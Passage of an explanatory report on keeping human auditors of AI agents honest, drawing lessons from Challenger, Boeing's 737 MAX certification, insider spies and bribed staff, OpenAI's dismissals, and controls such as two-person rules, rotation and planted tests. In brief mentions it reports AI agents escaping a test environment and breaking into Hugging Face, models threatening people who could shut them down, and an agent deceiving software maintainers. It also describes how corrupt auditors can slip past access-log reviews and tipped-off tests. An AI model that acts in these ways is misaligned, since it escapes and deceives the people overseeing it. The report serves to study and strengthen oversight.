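Vaughan argues that a waiver was NASA's regular way of recording that engineers had analysed a problem and judged it safe to fly, so the six waivers may not show a manager repeatedly overriding a safety rule. Even so, a procedure that lets one manager both impose and waive a constraint offers little protection when that manager is wrong.

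NASA had called off the launch on 27 January because of strong crosswinds, so its managers were still willing to delay a day for a danger they recognised. But crosswinds had a written limit, whereas managers had to judge whether a cold seal was safe. Schedule pressure may have had little effect on the first kind of decision and a large effect on the second. Similarly, competition made New York garages more lenient only where the rules left them discretion.

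Normalization explains the approvals from 1981 to 1985 well, including why honest engineers signed them, and it helps explain why Marshall's managers found the final warning weak. It explains much less well why Lund changed his vote within half an hour, with no new data. He did so under undue pressure, after a colleague told him to think like a manager.

An AI company could look for the same distinction in its own files. If auditors' private notes agree with their approvals, but the standard has slipped a little each month, the company has a drift problem. It could detect drift by keeping the original rule, comparing the current one with it, and counting how often someone has relaxed it. If auditors write down doubts and then approve anyway, the company should look at who spoke to them in between.

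### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Some of Boeing's engineers also had a formal duty to the public, whereas Thiokol's answered only to their employer and its customer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can't inspect every detail of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. About 1,500 Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such people itself and they reported to it directly.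 From 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to the FAA through the company.

The FAA also delegated more as the project went on. According to a government watchdog, the FAA first handed 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's representatives. By November 2016, they had 79 of 91 plans.

Investigators for a US House committee documented the commercial pressure on Boeing in a 2020 report. The company was trying to catch up with a fuel-efficient Airbus model that was selling well. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Managers had a countdown clock in a conference room.

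In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In DeAngelo's terms, the company discovered the problem but failed to report it.

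The investigators also obtained a Boeing survey of its authorised representatives from November 2016, two years before the first crash. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some may have counted a single awkward conversation as pressure, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey is probably the best measurement so far of undue pressure on people in a position like an AI auditor's. Since many people under pressure may be afraid to report it, as the 29% were, a company probably can't judge the pressure on its auditors by counting complaints.

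### What changed after the reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each new representative individually and to provide advisers whom representatives can consult. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work can be fined. The law also requires an expert review of safety culture at companies with delegated powers.

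The expert panel published its report on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and that some employees hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which the panel thought had reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. A company that gives AI auditors an independent reporting line would likewise leave them exposed to retaliation if engineering managers still influenced their bonuses.

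In October 2024, the government watchdog concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a representative had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee pressed the representative to sign off on it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

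So undue pressure was still happening almost three years after Congress made it punishable. The proposed penalty for all the violations together was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. By the economists' formula, a penalty that small is a weak deterrent even when detection is likely. In the same month, however, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, which the regulator had taken over after the crashes. The FAA evidently thought the company had improved.

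A Boeing representative who disagreed with her manager could, at least in principle, take the matter to a regulator with the power to stop deliveries. That option was not enough in 2012, and most people who review AI agents do not have it, which leaves them in a weaker position.

### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

Investigators studied Challenger and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster. Suppose engineers object to 200 releases, managers overrule them on 100, and one of those 100 ends in an accident. Investigators study that release and find an overruled warning, which makes overruling look reckless, but nobody writes a report about the 99 that ended harmlessly. If one of the 100 releases that managers held back would also have failed, the engineers knew no better than the managers which disputed releases were dangerous.

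A company could avoid this problem by recording every overruled objection and checking each one after a fixed time, whether or not anything went wrong. It would also need to investigate some actions that nobody had objected to, for the same reason Thiokol's engineers should have charted the undamaged flights.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the evidence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known historical war. Those who were told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Ray's memos seem unmistakable now, but managers in 1985 had to pick out the fatal problem from among hundreds of other shuttle parts without a backup, many of which also had worried engineers and extensive files.

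Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight. Boeing's 2016 survey is stronger evidence than anything its employees said after the crashes, because nobody answering it knew that the MAX would crash. Boisjoly's memo was also written without hindsight, but the decision to quote it was not, because historians looked for it as a result of what happened later.

### David Robinson's account

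The public has few such documents from AI companies, and mainly has the accounts of people who left and the companies' replies. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to The Indian Express, Robinson had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and had overseen safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that his main criticism is of "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well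 for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wanted redundancy like that of commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

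Robinson was in a good position to observe how launches worked, and a culture of constant launches is a plausible source of undue pressure, since each escalation threatens a launch date. But the complaint is about the company's general approach. In the interview, Robinson did not describe any occasion when a manager pressed someone to approve a flagged action. OpenAI's reply is equally general and gives no figures for how often it has held a model back or for how long. Both statements can be true, because a company can pause some launches and still take too little care over the rest.

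Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt obliged to stay and push for change, but thought this next to impossible at the company's pace. If other careful people reach the same conclusion and leave, the remaining staff will on average be more comfortable with the company's standards, and those standards could slip even if no one changes their mind.

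### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

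Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. In September, a news site reported that a new OpenAI model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It suspected three of its researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

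The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site. Each researcher describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company gave no reason except the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job."
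- Balesni had been arguing for an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning visible. He says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, he says, and removed company secrets from what he shared.
- Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email as the reason. She had needed the access for recruiting, and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer did. She says that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

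The Associated Press (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In an open letter, the three said they had acted in good faith and within the company's working norms at the time.

OpenAI rejects this. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use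 of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for its decisions, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. It also said it agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, the policies it says the researchers broke, or a description of the information it says they mishandled. It says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, a normal practice that may protect the researchers as well as the company. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, so they cannot supply these details either. Outsiders therefore cannot check either account.

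Both sides could also be partly right, since someone can break a real confidentiality rule while doing sincere safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or disappearing messages for work would help to tell these explanations apart. Korbak says using them is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. It would also help to know whether managers had discussed removing any of the three before the leak inquiry began.

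Korbak says that people still at OpenAI have told the three they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees can't tell from the public explanation which conduct led to the dismissals. An auditor who is unsure whether she may show a suspicious transcript to an outside expert will probably not show it.

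### Researchers and managers

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported a wider disagreement at OpenAI and Anthropic, after interviewing more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, the interviewees described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it. Some researchers thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models for now.

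Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report did not name the employees or include a response from executives to the specific claim about profits.

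Anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs, but it prevents readers from judging how much each source knows. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement at both companies, but it can't show how common the fear is. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, 24 worried people would be 0.3% of the staff. But the same 24 might also have come forward if half the staff were worried and hardly any of them dared to speak to a reporter. Boeing's survey dealt with this by asking the representatives themselves. An AI company could ask its auditors the same two questions, preferably before an accident, which would give people a reason to misremember what they had thought.

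## Case reports of insiders in trusted positions

Some people in trusted positions secretly work for someone else, though nobody has suggested this of Thiokol's managers or Boeing's representatives. Trials, confessions and official inquiries occasionally provide good, detailed evidence of how such insiders can go unnoticed. These records can't show how common insiders are, and the people in them may have been more careless than those who were never caught.

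### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. He spied for the Soviet Union, and later Russia, in three periods between 1979 and 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and the Soviets executed at least three of them.

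Hanssen approached Soviet intelligence on his own initiative, and did so again each time he resumed spying. He received more than $500,000, but the inspector general didn't think money was his only motive. Hanssen also wanted to prove his intelligence, had been fascinated by spying since childhood, and was convinced that he could get away with it. He later said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. The honesty condition for bribes would predict this, although a convicted spy has some reason to blame his employer's poor security. The inspector general doubted other explanations he gave, such as his claim that guilt had made him stop in 1991.

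In 1987, Hanssen became a supervisor in the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence, a job that attracted him because it gave him access to so many secrets. Wise's *Spy* describes how the FBI had two of the unit's analysts search decades of old reports for hints of a Soviet spy inside the bureau. Hanssen ran the study, so he was supervising a search for himself. According to the inspector general, a study of this kind worked through the leads in date order, had only reached the 1960s by late 1988, and ended the next summer without examining the recent losses. That order protected Hanssen whether or not he influenced it. An AI company could also put the culprit in charge of the search if it asked its most experienced auditor to find out how an attack got past review.

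Colleagues, relatives and technicians all noticed things that should have led to an investigation.

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 1987 | He revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector | Colleagues informally tried to limit his access, and a supervisor who heard about it made no record |
| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash | A supervisor in Chicago dismissed the concern |
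| 1992–94 | He broke into colleagues' computers | He reported it himself as a security flaw, and nobody questioned his motive |
| 1995–2000 | Technicians found password-breaking software on his computer | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and the security manager took no action |

The supervisor in Chicago broke no rule, because the FBI had no procedure requiring him to pass the report on. Hanssen's excuses, each just about believable on its own, would have been much harder to believe together, but almost none of these incidents went into his personnel or security file.

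The best evidence against Hanssen was in the FBI's computer system. He used it to search for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, and he would have struggled to explain those searches innocently. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had made an allegation. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* says that the bureau had also failed to properly restrict access to about 500 sensitive cases.

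Meanwhile, investigators had become convinced that the spy was a particular CIA officer. Several senior FBI managers doubted this, but they deferred to the team on the case, and the bureau expressed no doubt in its report to the Justice Department. The CIA suspended the innocent officer for nearly two years. The FBI identified Hanssen only after obtaining the Russian file on him, for which Wise says it paid $7 million.

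### Twitter's user data

Saudi Arabia found two insiders at Twitter. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships in the Middle East. In December 2014 he met a Saudi official in London, who gave him a luxury watch that Abouammo later valued at $42,000. He then began looking up private information about critics of the Saudi government. According to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, the official paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in February 2015, and another $100,000 after Abouammo had left the company.

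Twitter required its staff to protect user data and to report gifts from people who did business with the company. The gift rule relied on employees to report their own bribes.

The allegations against Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, have not been tested at trial because he fled. According to the NZ Herald, a go-between asked him to fly to Washington in May 2015 to meet an official who worked for a member of the Saudi royal family. He stayed less than 12 hours, and within a week he had started accessing user accounts in bulk. ABC News (2019) reports that he allegedly viewed data on more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had formally requested from Twitter. The unusual volume of searches, including some for people a government was trying to identify, was a fairly clear warning sign.

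Twitter confronted Alzabarah seven months later. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had alerted the company, so this discovery also began outside the organisation. Alzabarah said he had acted out of curiosity. Managers put him on leave and took his laptop, but the Justice Department says he left the country the next day and emailed his resignation on the way. He soon had a job in Saudi Arabia that let him continue working for its government. His motive is less clear than Abouammo's, but the job may have been part of his reward.

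A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned one of his convictions, which was for falsifying an invoice to obstruct the investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, instead of California. The Court did not question that he had sold user data.

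### Bribes at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to steal customer data. To answer ordinary questions, these workers needed access to customers' names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. The theft affected about 69,000 people.

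The staff apparently did it for money. Support work is often outsourced to places where wages are low, so a worker who is fired loses little. Under the honesty condition, someone who would lose $5,000 if caught, and has a 10% chance of being caught, has a financial reason to refuse a bribe only if it is below about $560.

In the months before the criminals emailed Coinbase a demand for $20 million, its monitoring caught support staff opening records without a business reason, and the company fired them. Reuters reported that one worker at an outsourcing firm in India was caught photographing her screen with her phone. Coinbase said it concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after it received the demand. It refused to pay and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

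Dismissing each person was reasonable, but it did not reveal who was paying them. If an AI company catches an auditor closing a flag for money, it should assume the briber has also approached her colleagues, and reread the flags they closed before announcing anything.

### Ten mistaken assumptions

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who had disagreed about extra guards, later co-wrote a guide to insider threats for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The guide is for people who protect nuclear sites, but most of its examples come from other settings. It lists ten assumptions to avoid, each of which has a counterpart in the cases above.

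| Mistaken assumption | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Serious insiders are a problem for other organisations | The FBI looked for its spy at the CIA and opened no inquiry into its own staff |
| Background checks are enough | The FBI rechecked Hanssen's background once in 25 years and left the warning signs it found unresolved |
| People will act on obvious warning signs | The Chicago supervisor did nothing about the unexplained cash |
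| Insiders don't conspire | Several Coinbase support workers sold data in the same campaign |
| One safeguard is enough | Twitter's rule on gifts failed as soon as one employee kept quiet |
| Workplace culture doesn't matter | Hanssen's subordinates saw him mishandle secrets but did not tell his superiors |
| Insiders don't know how to avoid the safeguards | Hanssen checked the FBI's own records to see whether anyone suspected him |
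| Staff follow security rules | FBI staff shared secrets so loosely that nobody could list who had known about two executed sources |
| Only malicious insiders matter | FBI staff mistakenly put files about the search for the spy on the shared system, where Hanssen found them |
| Prevention matters more than limiting the damage | Alzabarah fled the day after Twitter confronted him |

The guide's explanation of why people don't report warning signs is especially relevant to auditors. In 2009, Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the army was short of psychiatrists. His colleagues knew that he would soon move to another base, where other people would be responsible for him. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for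 his opinions would look discriminatory. His official reviews were all positive, and an investigator who looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist consulted no other personnel records.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The figure leaves out employees who worried someone but did no harm, just as Thiokol's chart left out flights without damage. If one employee in ten has worried someone and one in 5,000 is a saboteur, only about one in 500 of the employees who have worried someone is a saboteur. That is still about ten times the rate among all employees, so a warning sign justifies a discreet check of someone's access records, but not an accusation.

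Their advice about disgruntled staff applies better to sabotage than to spying. In the same study, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or dismissal. But the inspector general didn't think resentment or career disappointment could fully explain Hanssen's spying, and bribes seem to explain what Abouammo and the Coinbase workers did. An AI company that watched only its unhappy auditors might therefore miss those who take bribes for their verdicts.

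Criminals can force even loyal employees to act as insiders. In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Opening the vault required two managers, and the robbers took both their families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with helping the robbers willingly, but a court acquitted him. The case shows that a two-person rule does not protect against someone who can threaten both people, and that investigators may find it hard to tell a victim from an accomplice afterwards.

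### Insiders at AI companies

At least one person has already been convicted of stealing from an AI developer. Mint reports that in January 2026 a jury found a former Google engineer guilty of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China.

A more recent case at OpenAI has not been proved. On 30 September 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The following week, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), prosecutors allege that:

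- cameras recorded him near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it
- he had used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars
- a camera installed after the discovery filmed him checking behind the television
- he left a bag unattended that contained his identification and a similar recorder

His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to Mint, and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The complaint doesn't specify what he planned to do with any recordings, so his motive is unknown. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

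If the allegations are true, the questions about meeting rooms and the visits to a room he had no reason to use were warning signs. Investigators seem to have connected them only after someone found the device. Each would have looked trivial beforehand, since engineers often look up meeting rooms.

Before the arrest, OpenAI had been warning its staff about spies. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and gradually asks about work. Such training could help an honest auditor recognise an approach, but would do little to stop someone like Hanssen, who found his own buyer. A security consultant told the newspaper that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for the number, and his firm sells security assessments.

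Anthropic's known case involved outsiders with partial access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure happened before the company knew. No weights or customer data were exposed.

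The protections described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are meant to guard against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. As in February, they do not cover sophisticated insiders, whom ai.rud.is describes as "explicitly out of scope". Anthropic has controls that would hinder such insiders, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but it doesn't claim these would be enough against someone who already has access, knows the controls and can plan around them. It says no leading AI developer currently has controls that would be enough.

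Those protections mainly guard against theft of the weights, whereas a bribed auditor would only have to close a flag.

### Why nobody has reported a bribed auditor

No public case involves a bribed auditor of AI flags. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the job is new and few people do it. Suppose the industry had 200 auditors and one in 50 was corrupt. If each of those four had a 10% chance of being publicly exposed in a given year, there would be a 66% chance that none would be exposed that year.

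A bribed auditor would also leave fewer traces than the insiders in these cases. Hanssen searched for secret files he had no reason to read, Alzabarah allegedly opened thousands of accounts, and some Coinbase workers looked at records without a customer's request. A review of access logs could have exposed all of them. An auditor who closes a flag from her own queue hasn't opened any unusual records. Access logs would help only if she did something outside her assigned work, such as looking up who else was reviewing the project or whether anyone had reopened her cases. Software can log those searches, and someone outside her team should review the logs.

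Pressure on an auditor might come from an AI system rather than a person. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes threatened people who could shut them down. ai.rud.is describes a July 2026 test by a British government institute in which an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project. No public case shows an AI system successfully coercing an auditor at work.

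### The cost of suspicion

After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested for spying in 1994, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random lie-detector tests. Senior leaders refused, largely because they worried about accusing innocent people. That worry was reasonable. If five of an organisation's 10,000 employees were spies, a test that catches 80% of spies but also fails 2% of innocent people would flag four spies and about 200 innocent employees. Some spies also pass the test, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that Ames had passed his.

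But the FBI also neglected measures that would have led it to accuse far fewer people. It could have reviewed searches of its case system or required employees to disclose their finances, which Hanssen said would have deterred him most.

Suspicion based on nationality has a similar problem. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials consider employing Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness, but China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 employees are foreign nationals, and they are three times as likely as citizens to be spies. About three of the five spies would then be foreign nationals. Distrusting all foreign nationals would put roughly 1,000 innocent people under suspicion for each spy, and would miss the two spies who were American citizens, as Hanssen and Ames were.

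Dismissing a warning about insiders can also be deadly. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she thought it would damage her claim to be secular, and two of the bodyguards killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for purely political reasons. Still, the officials were responding to a specific and recent conflict, which is a better reason for caution than nationality alone.

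Distrust can also make an organisation less secure. Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are less likely to report odd behaviour or point out weaknesses. An auditor who thinks her employer suspects her because of where she was born may leave for a competitor, or stay and avoid drawing attention to herself. If a stranger then offers her money or threatens relatives abroad, she may be afraid to tell the company, and it would lose its best chance of learning about the approach. The OpenAI dismissals may have had a similar effect.

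A company can reduce these harms by checking everyone's access in the same way and investigating specific conduct, such as a search nobody can explain. It should also help employees who report a bribe or a threat, including by protecting their families. Otherwise an honest auditor who is threatened has to choose between trusting her employer and giving in to the threat.

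## Separation of duties, rotation, planted tests and outside review

Banks, airports and armies can't tell in advance which employees will take a bribe, give in to a threat or stop paying attention. They therefore try to arrange the work so that one unreliable person can do only limited harm, or so that someone soon notices. AI companies can copy most of these arrangements, although each protects against only some kinds of failure.

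### Dividing the work

Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. One clerk approves an invoice, another pays it, and someone else compares the payments with the bank's records. This means a clerk who invents a supplier needs a colleague's help to collect the money.

Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000 people, let its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, control the accounts almost alone. She stole $53.7 million between 1990 and 2012, and the town's outside accountants didn't notice. A clerk who filled in for her during a long absence asked the bank for all the statements and found an account the clerk had never heard of.

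In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned the bookkeepers' practice into rules for software. In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Anyone who approves a program or edits its entries in the list may not run it. The system also records every change in a log that nobody can rewrite.

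A company could apply these rules to flags. The software would block an engineer from closing a flag on an agent she started, and an auditor who closes flags could not edit the criteria for closing them. The log would record every verdict, including those later reversed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls, and federal agencies must apply it to all but their least sensitive systems. NIST advises that the people who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit records. The equivalent in AI review is to deny auditors access to the records of who has searched or reopened their cases.

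Evidence on how well separation of duties works comes mostly from detected frauds. In its 2024 survey of such cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners attributed more than half to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. That suggests controls matter, but hindsight may inflate the figure, because investigators who find a fraud can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it.

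Dividing the work defends against a bribed auditor who acts alone. It does little about undue pressure if everyone involved reports to the same manager, and nothing about alert fatigue. It also takes staff time and causes delays. When Anthropic overhauled its training environments in spring 2026, it asked their builders to test and fix them, then required a new certification before any fixed environment could return to training. This counts as separation of duties only if someone other than the builder does the certifying.

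### Requiring two people

A two-person rule requires two people to take part in the same act. US military rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to recognise if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In a missile launch centre, the two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

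The rule depends on each person being willing to stop or report the other. In 2014, the US Air Force suspended 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. The case involved exams rather than weapons, but it shows that carefully vetted people can still protect one another on a large scale.

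Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and makes people with special privileges log in again every hour. An employee who wanted to steal the weights would therefore need a colleague's approval and then a fairly long time to copy them. The approval rule doesn't restrict people with standing access, but Anthropic reduced the number of such accounts in spring 2026, which should make the rule more useful.

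The company could also publish how often the second employee refuses. A refusal rate of zero might mean that nobody makes improper requests, or that the second employee approves everything, as most nurses in effect did when a colleague told them the dose. The company could find out which by planting a few improper requests.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will apply to AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody will be allowed to act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

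The word "separately" matters because a primed check adds little. But the Act's introductory notes allow the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggest that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. An operator and a colleague at the next desk could meet that standard without either reaching an independent judgment. The rule doesn't apply to the review of AI agents inside companies.

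A two-person rule is most useful where speed matters little and a single wrong approval could be disastrous. NIST warns against relying on such a rule where people may have to respond immediately to protect the public. A sensible version for flagged actions lets any one auditor pause an agent but requires two people to restart it.

### Random assignment and rotation

Clark and Wilson noted that an organisation could make collusion riskier by choosing at random who performs each step. Random assignment, which was also part of the Gujarat reforms, takes almost no effort when software distributes the work, but it doesn't help if everyone on the team is under the same deadline.

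Rotation is meant to break up existing relationships, since a favour is worth less to someone who may never deal with the same person again. The economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory bribery game, in which some participants kept the same partner throughout and others got a new partner at random each round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of bribes and the number of harmful decisions officials made in return.

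Accounting offers much more evidence, but it is mixed. The EU generally requires listed companies to change their accounting firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. The United States requires only a new lead partner every five years. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in an accounting firm's first three years with a client, and found no sign that it was more likely after a long relationship. Part of this pattern could be because companies in trouble may change accounting firms more often.

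Italy is a better test because it has required audit firms to rotate since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new audit firms there spent about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. New auditors need time to learn how a company works, and until they do, they can miss things their predecessors would have noticed.

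Changing the audit partner while keeping the same firm seems to work better. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese companies that had to change audit partners. The auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. A partner who knows a successor will soon read the files has a reason to fix any problems in them. An AI company could get some of this benefit by moving auditors between projects on a fixed schedule and having each newcomer review a sample of recently closed cases.

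American bank regulators recommend a simpler form of rotation, in which employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks away each year. This catches frauds that need daily upkeep, as Crundwell's did. It could also catch an auditor who has to keep closing flags on the same project, but probably not one who took money to close a single flag.

### What airports learned from planted tests

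Airports first used planted tests to counter inattention among screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. The screener then gets a message that she either caught a test image or missed something. The tests score screeners' performance and give them the regular feedback that auditors of AI agents mostly lack.

The scores can also show when working conditions are poor. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used them to study screeners at an Australian airport, and found that detection fell as time on shift increased, but only when bags arrived quickly. An AI company could use planted tests to measure how long its auditors can read transcripts before their detection rate falls.

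But inserted images test only one step. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him failed to find the fake bomb taped to his back. Undercover tests like these test the whole process, from the machines to the search that follows an alarm. A staged attack does the same for AI oversight if it has to pass the monitor and filters before it reaches an auditor.

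Screeners can also learn about the tests in advance. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that staff at San Francisco's airport tipped off screeners about undercover testers between August 2003 and May 2004. Some staff tracked the testers on security cameras and passed on their descriptions. Rahman's scheme for paying monitors also fails once someone reveals which violations are staged. The employer is then worse off than with no test, because it trusts the scores.

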